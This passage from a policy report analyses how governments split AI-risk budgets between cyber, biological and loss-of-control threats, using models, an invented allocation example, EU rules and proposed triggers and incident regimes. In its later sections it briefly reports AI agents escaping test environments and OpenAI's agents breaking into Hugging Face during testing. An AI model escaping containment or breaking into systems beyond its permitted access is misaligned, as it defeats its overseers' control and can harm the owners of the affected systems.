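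Congress has partly protected NIST's budget. The administration asked for a $325 million cut for 2026, MeriTalk reports, but Congress appropriated $1.85 billion, including $55 million for work on AI, according to the lawmakers' letter *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). This did not prevent the losses at CAISI, where directors came and went while funding stayed at $10 million a year. As at FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, a stable budget can hide a decline in an agency's capabilities.

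Biosecurity could lose more if federal research funding falls, because much of its expertise is in laboratories that depend on research money. The White House's chief science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

### Companies, advocates and foundations

Companies and campaigners can reinforce priorities by asking for money, supplying evidence or doing work that the government lacks staff for. The British trade body techUK had asked ministers for more AISI funding and for support for cyber, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the extra £120 million "a welcome win". This doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, because ministers had other reasons to act after a summer of incidents with AI agents and an October emergency over flaws in PHP.

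Cyber has the most obvious commercial supporters. In ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), executives from Sophos and Veeam, which sell security and data-protection software, welcomed the cyber measures. The head of MetaCompliance, which sells security training, told Professional Security that training would be key to the measures' success. These executives know the subject and may well be right. Some companies profit from biosecurity too, but they sell mainly to governments, so they have a smaller market from which to fund lobbying.

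AI companies support work on several threats. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although CAISI tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. HM Treasury called this a vote of confidence. The credits will probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide, and if the lab builds its work around their models, it might find them harder to criticise or replace.

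Officials also rely on these companies for evidence about which threats are serious. CSIS based much of its case on AI and bioterrorism on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety assessments of their own models. Vice President JD Vance has said Washington should be sceptical when large technology companies ask for regulation, because heavy rules can crush start-ups and strengthen established firms. CSIS replies that the companies' warnings about biological weapons are well founded, and notes that even Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who usually firmly opposes AI regulation, has accepted that this risk deserves special attention. Agreement between rivals is some evidence that a warning is sincere, but independent tests would be better, and CAISI has very few people to do them.

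Advocates can fill gaps in official expertise. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million for CAISI in 2026, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reports. The Institute for Progress, an outside group, had produced a detailed estimate that included salaries and computing costs. It based its figures partly on conversations with organisations that evaluate AI models, and those organisations may benefit if governments do more testing.

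Some groups call for action on one threat and others for a general approach. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a trust fund for detecting biological threats, with money set aside for several years. The Institute for Progress wants the government to be ready for surprises in any field. The podcaster Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* for measures such as mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A general proposal is less likely to favour one threat, but it may be harder to win support for, because no department or industry has an obvious claim to the money.

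Philanthropists can influence priorities by funding experts who work in government. In 2023 Politico reported that money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped pay for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the network around these fellows steered politicians towards speculative catastrophes. Horizon said it did not prescribe what its fellows did. Both accounts could be true, since a funder can affect an office's priorities by choosing which experts to support, even if it gives them no instructions.

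### Catastrophic and present harms

These critics argue more broadly that attention to AI catastrophes displaces work on harms people already suffer, such as biased decisions, fake sexual images and wrongful arrests. They also suspect that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful and directing regulation at future models. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that many computer scientists think the warnings are exaggerated.

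Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which gives the critics some support. But GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the reorganisation also created a team to study criminal misuse, including how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, a present harm. Ministers seem to have preferred harms that they could describe as crime or security, whether present or future, over unfairness.

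A common reply is that people can worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms from AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that one worry doesn't displace the other in public opinion. It is weaker evidence about governments, because voters can take on a new worry without giving up another, while agencies need staff to work on each new risk.

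Alongside its security measures, Britain's October package included an extra £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards, according to HM Treasury. That is much less than the security money, but labour market research also costs much less than building laboratories.

Whether work on one AI risk displaces work on another probably depends on what is scarce. The Treasury can fund jobs research without taking money from biosecurity. But CAISI has few specialists, so if they had to test models for bias, they would have less time to test whether models help with weapons, and vice versa. The critics' case is therefore strongest for small expert bodies. For these bodies, a larger budget might do more to settle the dispute than choosing between the two kinds of harm.

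## Dividing a limited budget between unequal threats

A larger budget makes it easier to choose between threats, but governments still have to decide how to divide it. Spending the money on the biggest risk, or giving every threat the same amount, usually wastes money because neither rule is based on how much harm the spending would prevent.

### Why the simple rules fail

The biggest risk may be hard to reduce with money. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated different ways of dividing a budget. Spending according to the size of each risk sometimes achieved only 60% of the best possible risk reduction. Ranking projects by how much risk they removed per pound achieved 98–100%, except with very small budgets. Cox chose conditions that favoured the simple formulas, so they may do worse in practice.

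A budget that doesn't match the size of the risks is therefore not proof of bad priorities. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the agency's spending with the risks it managed. They found that spending followed public perceptions and did not go mainly to the risks they considered largest. But some of those risks may also have been the most expensive to reduce.

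The United States has tried something close to equal division, though among states rather than threats. Quadrifoglio (2021) describes how the Department of Homeland Security first gave every state a guaranteed minimum from its grants, then distributed the rest. The usual practice is instead to allocate all the money first and then top up only the states that fall below the minimum. Veronique de Rugy, a critic quoted by Quadrifoglio, accepted that terrorists could strike anywhere but objected that nobody had given a reasoned case for spreading the money so evenly.

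People seem to lean towards even division without any rule requiring it. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between three threats to human survival. They told participants how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Measured by normalised entropy, where 1 is a perfectly equal split, participants' divisions averaged about 0.94 and the best possible divisions about 0.76. Participants gave more to threats that spending would reduce more, but the difference was too small.

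### The last pound

A better rule is to compare how much harm the last pound spent on each threat prevents. If the last pound spent on cyber threats prevents less harm than one more pound would prevent if spent on biological threats, moving it reduces total harm. The government can keep moving money this way until the last pound prevents the same amount of harm for every threat it funds. A threat should get nothing if even its first pound would prevent less harm than that.

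Valverde and Farrow (2008), in *Federal Decision Making for Homeland Security*, derive this rule for a government that protects several sites from terrorists. They conclude that some sites should get no protection even though they could be attacked. They also apply the rule to the choice between preventing attacks and limiting the damage, so it can be used to divide money within a threat as well as between threats.

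The same reasoning can set the size of the whole budget. In *The National Strategy for Homeland Security*, the US government said it should spend only where the benefit of reducing risk was worth the additional cost. It accepted that some risk would always remain.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real threats. Suppose a government has £40 million to spend on three threats, and that spending *x* million on a threat leaves this much harm:

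remaining harm = L · exp(−x/c)

L is the expected harm if the government spends nothing. Each additional c million spent cuts the remaining harm by about 63%, so a larger c means the benefit of extra spending shrinks more slowly. Cyber has L = 60 and c = 10, biological risk has L = 90 and c = 30, and loss of control has L = 30 and c = 30.

Each additional £1 million prevents roughly (L/c) · exp(−x/c) units of harm. The first million prevents about 6 units for cyber, 3 for biology and 1 for loss of control, so cyber gets all the money at first, although biology is the bigger threat. After £6.9 million, the benefit of cyber spending has fallen to 3 units per million, and biology starts to get money too. From then on, biology gets £3 for every £1 for cyber, because its benefits fall a third as fast. When the £40 million runs out, cyber has £15.2 million and biology has £24.8 million. The last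 million in each prevents about 1.3 units of harm. Loss of control gets nothing, because its first million would prevent only about 1 unit.

| Division | Cyber (£m) | Biological (£m) | Loss of control (£m) | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180.0 |
| Everything on cyber | 40 | 0 | 0 | 121.1 |
| Everything on the biggest threat | 0 | 40 | 0 | 113.7 |
| Equal split | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 92.8 |
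| In proportion to L | 13.3 | 20 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Best division | 15.2 | 24.8 | 0 | 82.5 |

The equal split does much better than spending everything on one threat, because the first pounds spent on any threat achieve the most, and it provides those first pounds for every threat. Dividing the money equally is a reasonable choice for officials who know very little about the threats.

Loss of control would start to get money if the budget rose above about £50.9 million. It gets nothing because of the size of the budget as well as the size of the threat, so a minister could not fairly describe this as a finding that the threat is unimportant.

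A real government would have to estimate both L and c. Research on homeland security has mostly helped with L. Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, compared ten hazards on a standard set of measures and examined how the uncertainty varied between them. RAND (2018) assessed natural and man-made threats for the Department of Homeland Security to identify the greatest ones. Estimates of c are scarcer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes estimating c for cyberattacks by modelling each step of an attack with and without AI to find where defences would help most. Biological risk and loss of control are harder to model this way because there is much less evidence about each step.

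### Regret and hedging

Suppose specialists disagree about the biological threat, and some think L is 90 while others think it is 30. If the true value is 30, the best division is about £21.1 million for cyber and £9.5 million for each of the other threats, which leaves 51.1 units of harm.

Regret is the extra harm from planning for the wrong case, compared with the best plan the government could have made had it known the truth. Planning for 90 when the truth is 30 adds about 5.2 units of harm, while planning for 30 when the truth is 90 adds about 12.3. Officials who had to choose between these two plans should plan for 90 unless they thought it had less than about a 30% chance of being right.

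They can also hedge by choosing a division that is not ideal in either case but is never far wrong.

| Plan | Cyber, biological, loss of control (£m) | Regret if L is 90 | Regret if L is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for 90 | 15.2, 24.8, 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Plan for 30 | 21.1, 9.5, 9.5 | 12.3 | 0 |
| Hedge | 18.6, 19.4, 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

This hedge has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Officials can find it without estimating how likely each case is, so the method is useful under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities. But officials have to agree on which cases to consider, and adding an extreme one may determine the whole plan.

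Another method for deep uncertainty is to set a limit on the harm the government will accept, then find the division of the budget that stays within it for the widest range of estimates. If the limit is 90 units, planning for a biological L of 90 keeps harm within it as long as the true L is below about 107. The hedge does so up to about 100, and planning for an L of 30 only up to about 83. Ministers who mainly want to avoid a very bad result would therefore spend more on biology than ministers who want to avoid regret.

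Overestimating a threat can do more harm than underestimating it. If the biological L were either 30 or 0, preparing needlessly would add about 6.1 units of loss, while failing to prepare would add only about 2.0. The advice to "err on the side of caution" is therefore unsafe when caution about one threat takes money from another.

Research can be worth paying for even if it prevents no harm itself. If 90 and 30 were equally likely, finding out which was correct before dividing the money would be worth about £1.9 million, or nearly 5% of the budget. That is an upper limit, because real studies seldom settle such a question, as the arguments over the biological laboratory trial showed.

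### Lead times, shared tools and adversaries

The example assumes that all spending works immediately. But a vaccine or a laboratory takes years, and money that arrives after an outbreak starts may prevent very little of the harm. A government may therefore have to fund slow projects before the evidence seems to justify them. It also can't recover much of the money it spends on a laboratory that turns out to be unnecessary. *The Economics of Homeland Security Expenditures* (Farrow, 2007) includes this kind of irreversibility in its models of security spending. One sensible compromise is to pay early for the cheap but slow stages, such as designs, permits and training, and delay the expensive construction until more is known.

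The example also assumes that each pound helps with only one threat. Suppose each million spent on an emergency coordination centre would prevent 0.6 units of cyber harm, 0.5 of biological harm and 0.4 of harm from loss of control. The total of 1.5 is more than the 1.3 that the last million prevents in the best division. But the cyber and biology departments would each reject the centre, because each could prevent more harm in its own field by spending the money itself. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2022) similarly argue that helping groups to think and decide better would improve resilience to many kinds of catastrophe.

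Two projects can also prevent the same harm or fail together. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that a priority list then gives the wrong answer because it scores each project separately. He recommends comparing whole portfolios of projects, as an investor would.

Attackers pose a different problem because they can respond to defences. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a government and a terrorist who each choose how much effort to make. Better defences can discourage the terrorist or lead him to try harder. In one example, a government with a single target spends its money protecting it from attack. When a second target is added that the terrorist prefers, the government protects the second from attack and the first from natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier conclude that protecting many separate targets from terrorists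 is often poor value, because terrorists can move to a less defended one. This makes protection from natural disasters, and measures that help in any emergency, relatively more attractive.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, also find that the best way to divide a budget depends on the source of the danger. They advise putting the money where it achieves most when chance determines where harm occurs, but spreading it to protect the most vulnerable sites when facing an intelligent adversary.

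Attackers probably switch targets more often than they switch types of attack. A ransomware gang that can't get into a bank may try a hospital, but it is unlikely to turn to biological weapons, because it wants money. A state or terrorist group that wants to cause as much damage as possible has more reason to switch types of attack. So attackers' ability to adapt is a strong argument for spreading cyber defences across many organisations, but a weaker one for moving money from cyber to biological defence.

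### Catastrophic tails and the price of a death

An average can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that loss of control causes 10,000 units of harm, and that spending reduces this harm in the same proportion as the rest. The L for loss of control rises from 30 to 40, and it gets about £0.3 million. If the chance is 1% instead, L rises to 130 and loss of control gets £20.5 million, more than half the budget. Nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the best division may depend mostly on little more than a guess.

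*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a very large possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability, and that this should affect how governments divide time and resources. In the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove existential risk from AI, even if its probability were at the very bottom of the range that AI experts give. This supports a much larger budget, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to spend the money well, because the model assumes that the spending works.

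If governments ever spent on that scale, the simple rule would need changing. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes, each of which would halve future consumption. Society can prevent either by giving up 35% of its consumption. Considered alone, preventing either is worth up to 40%. But after society has paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only about 33%, so it should prevent just one. The paper also shows that preventing the most serious catastrophe first can be a mistake, because preventing a cheaper combination of others may be better. Current AI budgets are far too small a share of national income for these effects to matter much.

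How much a society would pay to prevent a threat depends partly on how averse it is to risk. Martin and Pindyck, who stress that their numbers are rough, compare frequent bioterrorist attacks, each costing about 3% of consumption, with a rare climate catastrophe costing 20%. A moderately risk-averse society would pay about the same to prevent either, just under 5% of consumption. A more risk-averse society would pay 18% to prevent the climate catastrophe and 8% to prevent bioterrorism, although the bioterrorist attacks do more damage on average over time.

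Humanity's chance of surviving several threats is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga and colleagues point out that if humanity had a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% would do more good than raising the 40% to 80%. This effect has little practical importance unless the risks are very high. Elga agreed in an online discussion that it makes only a modest difference when the chance of surviving each threat is above 90%.

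Using a single unit of harm also requires deciding how much money is equivalent to a death. Martin and Pindyck assume that a life is worth six times what a person consumes in a lifetime. On that assumption, the death of 1% of the population is as bad as a fall in consumption of at least 5%. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the increase in American homeland security spending after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life saved, compared with the $1 million to $10 million that regulators normally accept. The definition of catastrophe in the 2025 expert survey implied a value of only $100,000 per death.

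Suppose all the biological harm in the invented example consists of deaths and all the cyber harm is financial. If ministers doubled the value they put on a death and nothing else changed, cyber spending would fall from £15.2 million to £10 million. Technical advisers can show ministers how much this choice affects spending, but they have no special authority to make it.

### The case for concentration

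The argument for dividing the budget depends mostly on diminishing returns. As long as each additional pound achieves as much as the one before, the government should spend it on the threat where money works best. The invented example has diminishing returns from the first pound, but real programmes often need a minimum investment before they achieve anything. Zhuang and Bier acknowledge this limitation in their own model.

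Suppose the government has to spend £20 million on a laboratory before its biological programme reduces any harm. With a budget of £40 million, the best division that includes the laboratory leaves 116.6 units of harm, while spending £23.4 million on cyber and £16.6 million on loss of control leaves 113.0. The government should therefore spend nothing on biological threats, even though they are the biggest of the three. A small biological programme would be the worst choice because it would pay for only part of a laboratory and prevent no harm. With a budget of £60 million, the laboratory becomes worth building, so a threshold can also be a reason to ask for more money or to share a laboratory with another country.

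The case is stronger when experts are scarce. If a government has money but only 30 people who can test frontier models, it should apply the rule to their time instead. Splitting them into three teams of ten might leave each team unable to finish a difficult test before the next model came out. The argument is weaker when the specialists can't do one another's jobs.

A good reason to do the cyber work first is that a government should act while a policy window is open. After Mythos, delaying the cyber measures could have meant losing them altogether, while a proposal on biology might have failed whenever ministers made it.

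A window of political support for action on a threat is not always a reason to spend more on it. Suppose the window halves the cost of cyber protection because companies cooperate and legislators stop objecting. In the invented example, the best cyber budget then falls from £15.2 million to £11.7 million. The government still gets more cyber protection than before, and it can move £3.5 million to biological threats.

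The window may instead bring new money that Parliament will approve only for cyber. The government should normally accept it, because refusing would leave less money in total. If Parliament added £10 million for cyber to the original £40 million, the best division of the £50 million would give cyber £17.7 million. The government could then add £7.7 million from its existing budget to the new £10 million, and spend the remaining £32.3 million on biology. Officials would have to be willing to take £7.5 million of general funding away from cyber just when people were most worried about it.

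## Arrangements that keep several threats in view

Few ministers would take money from cyber defence during a cyber scare, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Most proposals for keeping several threats in view therefore settle some questions before anyone is alarmed, or give the work to people who must do it whatever is in the news. Europe has put some of these arrangements into law, but many American ones are still proposals.

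### A list of risks fixed by rule

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must assess the same four risks for each of their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that this is always required. A company therefore can't skip biological weapons, even when most public attention is on hacking. The American order of June 2026 has no such protection, since it defined dangerous models by their cyber skills alone.

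The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, requires a company to define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. Before release, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

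Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Within weeks, the AI Office began using the mildest of its powers, the request for information, to ask leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office also wrote to more than 30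 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, so some of the same officials probably had to divide their time between copyright and safety.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither account mentions a fine or comparable questions about biological risk. The code makes companies assess all four risks, but news coverage may still influence which answers officials examine first.

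A more serious weakness is that companies choose their own tiers and do most of the assessment themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims. The code already helps a little, because companies normally have to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

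The AI Office in Brussels needs staff to read the findings. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler.

A fixed list could also miss a new kind of danger. The code therefore tells companies to look for other systemic risks, and its drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years.

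### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments that require companies to look for a danger still have to decide what to do when it is found. They can set a trigger, which links an observable condition to a specific action. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) gives an example from 2023. H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to tell the President immediately.

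Panjabi told him to wait. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual number of cases. Agreeing on this sign in advance protected officials from both overreacting and doing nothing. If the virus had been spreading, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

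Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with a response. If there were evidence that somebody without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, he would have models independently tested before release. If an AI-generated sequence of concern appeared in an order for synthetic DNA or in an automated laboratory, he would turn to tools for marking and tracing such sequences. If AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, he would expand screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories.

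These pairs do not quite work as triggers. Officials would need the independent tests to learn that a novice had solved an expert's problem, and the tracing tools to recognise an AI-generated sequence, so both must already be in place. Only the wider screening is a response, and the American government ordered some of it in November without waiting for a trigger. A complete trigger would specify what happens next, for example that the developer delays release for 30 days while the health department checks its stocks.

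A trigger's wording also affects whether it is met. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial would have met the trigger "AI probably helps novices" but not "researchers are 95% sure that AI helps novices". They would probably have met "at least a 10% chance that AI doubles a novice's success", because the trial's interval implies a chance of roughly 14%.

Bank regulators already use triggers. Under rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, they score large banks on their importance to the world financial system. Chatham House notes that a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and stricter planning and capital requirements. Regulators can calculate these scores from the banks' own figures, but specialists have no agreed measure of biological uplift. A badly chosen AI trigger might go off with every new model until officials ignored it, or it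 might never go off. Governments could reduce this problem by attaching minor, reversible actions to uncertain triggers and keeping more burdensome ones for clearer evidence.

### A permanent centre for threat information

Panjabi mentions five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. One user was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but an intelligence agency might have been better able to judge whether any of these users was dangerous. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and agencies could combine what they know. Hersman used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

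The centre would assess threats, test frontier models using classified information and pass on warnings in a crisis. Companies would share information such as dangerous prompts and the results of capability tests, but not records that identify users. In return, they would get intelligence about real threats and some legal protection. Currently, a company that shares weapons-related findings may break export control law, so it is often safer not to share them. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2015 by protecting companies that share information about cyber threats.

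Hersman would start with biological risk. She notes that cyber already has better-developed ways of sharing information, and that White House guidance from June on partnerships with AI companies focused on cyber. Starting with biology would help correct the 2026 imbalance toward cyber. It would also give the centre a narrower scope than a full comparison of threats requires, since Hersman says little about loss of control or political manipulation.

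Hersman's main model for a biological centre is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together specialists from several intelligence agencies. Its analysts have many real attacks to study, but Hersman acknowledges that biological cases are rare. A biological centre might therefore have little intelligence to combine with what companies provide, at least at first. It would also have few staff, because clearing people from companies is slow and only American citizens could see the most sensitive material.

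Companies will share bad news more readily if regulators can't use it to punish them, so Hersman wants a firewall between the centre and enforcement. But then the officials who knew most about a dangerous model might be unable to stop its release. The firewall would need an exception for temporary measures that protect the public without punishing anyone, such as a short delay.

### Reporting incidents to a security agency

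Hersman's centre relies largely on cooperation, whereas *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty for companies to report incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and examine the model to find the cause. It could then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

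Under this definition, a company may have to report an incident even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if it had claimed that its released model could not help novices with a certain kind of laboratory work, and a study found that it could, the company would have a day to report the finding. Under the European code, the deadline depends on the harm done. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to someone's health.

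The European reporting deadlines suit cyber threats because a break-in counts as an incident as soon as it happens. If a model taught someone to grow a pathogen, there might be nothing to report until people fell ill. Loss of control also gets some coverage in the United States. Stix and colleagues note that California law includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers must report.

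European experience suggests that a duty to report is not enough, partly because companies cannot report information they do not have. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told ECO that companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

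Ortega's plan would also have missed the best-known incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, because it covers models only after their public release. Ortega accepts that governments could extend the security cases to models that companies use internally, and this incident is a strong reason to do so. The plan's broad definition of an incident is harder to defend. It could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, and companies might respond by making claims too vague for any event to weaken. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a poor security case before release.

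Incident reports may even make priorities less balanced. If companies filed 200 reports about cyber in a year and two about biology, officials would have far more new cyber cases to discuss. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of biological accidents and near misses involving AI, which would partly remedy this. The registry would build on existing schemes for reporting laboratory accidents.

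### Independent tests and controlled access

Some developers let outside biologists test their models. But SecureBio points out that access varies, that companies often decide what to test, and that nobody has to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological tests for any model the government buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits. Standard tests would also let officials compare different companies' models, which they can't do reliably when each company designs its own tests.

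Officials need to know both what a model can do and which requests it will refuse. SecureBio's index of biological capabilities mainly measures the first. The BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even when they are disguised, and still answers harmless ones.

SecureBio also wants national rules that keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. GovAI would add a requirement that laboratories show they work safely before using the riskiest models. These controls would inconvenience some honest researchers, and they work only if a company controls access to the model. Since downloadable models are not far behind the best commercial ones, controlled access mainly delays the spread of these capabilities.

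A reader of SecureBio's essay asked how testers could prove that a model with a higher score would make a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. They probably can't, judging by the arguments over the 2025 trial. But a cheap test can still help officials decide which models to put through an expensive laboratory trial, as long as they don't treat the score as proof of danger.

Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which approved experts would check models and give those that pass a seal of approval. SecureBio leaves open who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen then, so its proposal also depends on somebody agreeing on triggers.

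### Layers of biosecurity

Tests and access controls do not help if an attacker uses a model that nobody tested. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that together cover the whole route to a biological attack, because an attacker might get past any one of them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes the measures' aims as controlling dangerous information, keeping people from getting materials, detecting misuse early and deterring attackers. RAND's researchers were concerned with events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Steph Guerra, who led the work, notes that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people without technological help.

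Several weak barriers can together stop most attempts. If nine independent barriers each stopped only one attempt in five, about 13% of attempts would get past all of them. But real barriers are not independent. Guerra warns that AI may help people get around biosecurity controls, and one capable model could weaken several barriers at once. If the nine barriers worked like three independent ones, about 51% of attempts would succeed.

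Some defenses help against an outbreak whether or not AI contributed to it. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) combines disease surveillance and methods for tracing a pathogen's origin with AI-specific measures, such as filters on biological design tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also go beyond prevention, with chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for investment in AI that improves surveillance, diagnosis and treatment.

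Layered biosecurity is therefore a good choice for ministers who are unsure how much AI adds to biological risk. It also covers accidents, which GovAI expects to become a greater concern as AI draws more people with little safety training into biological work.

Layering is less helpful to a minister who can pay for only three of the nine measures. Even if no single measure is enough, some may not be worth their cost. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so there may still be time to find out which measures achieve the most. Meanwhile, governments should start on those that take years to build.

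### General capacity and crisis protocols

Governments can also build capacity that is useful in almost any emergency. Chatham House recommends building it before an AI crisis, because the response to the financial crisis worked best where officials could use existing institutions. It suggests investing in AI safety institutes, networks for exchanging technical expertise, and agreements that governments negotiate in advance and can activate quickly. It also concludes from the WannaCry attack that countries need both their own technical responders and channels for working with other countries.

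The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says governments must be able to understand the situation, adapt policy quickly and respond to incidents. SecureBio cites reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign users. Speed alone is not enough in such cases, and a protocol could settle beforehand who makes the decision, what evidence they need and how a company can challenge it.

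For loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect. They also advise organisations to give an AI agent only the access and permissions it needs for its task. This limits the damage whether the agent malfunctions or has harmful aims, so an organisation does not have to decide which is more likely.

Governments may find it harder to bring in the right experts than to make the right plans. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American experts in AI security work outside government, and that hiring and security clearance are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. Hersman cites a proposal for a reserve of experts whom the government would vet in advance. A reserve that included virologists as well as security engineers would be a fairly cheap way to prepare for a threat that was not yet prominent.

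General capacity can gradually become specialised. After 2001, Alabama's emergency officials had to include terrorism in nearly all their exercises, and a government alarmed about hacking could impose the same requirement for cyberattacks. A shared team, unlike separate teams, may also be needed for two threats in the same week. If each threat required the team in 10% of weeks and the two were unrelated, both would require it in 1% of weeks, or about once every two years. With AI, the two might coincide more often, since one new model can improve at both hacking and biology.

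### Coverage and legal status

The table shows how much of this existed by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Threats covered | Legal status | Exists or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk list | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber; manipulation | Voluntary code that helps companies comply with a binding law | Exists; enforcement has begun |
| Panjabi's triggers | Biological | None | Proposed |
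| Hersman's fusion centre | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, starting with biology | None; some parts may need legislation | Proposed |
| EU incident reporting | Serious harm of many kinds | Binding duty; the code sets out deadlines | Exists |
| Ortega's incident regime | Extreme threats to national security | Would need legislation | Proposed |
| Independent biological tests and controlled access | Biological | Mostly voluntary in the US; outside testing is part of the EU code | Partly exists |
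| Layered biosecurity | Biological, whatever the cause | Mixed; American DNA screening rules bind recipients of federal research money | Partly exists |
| General capacity, protocols and exercises | Any, in principle | Mostly government policy | Partly exists |

Most of the American proposals that look beyond cyber focus on biology. Only the European list has a separate entry for political manipulation, and outside Europe and California, loss of control gets much less attention than biology. If governments adopted all the biological proposals and nothing else, they would be preparing for only two prominent threats, cyber and biological.

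### A biological warning during a cyber emergency

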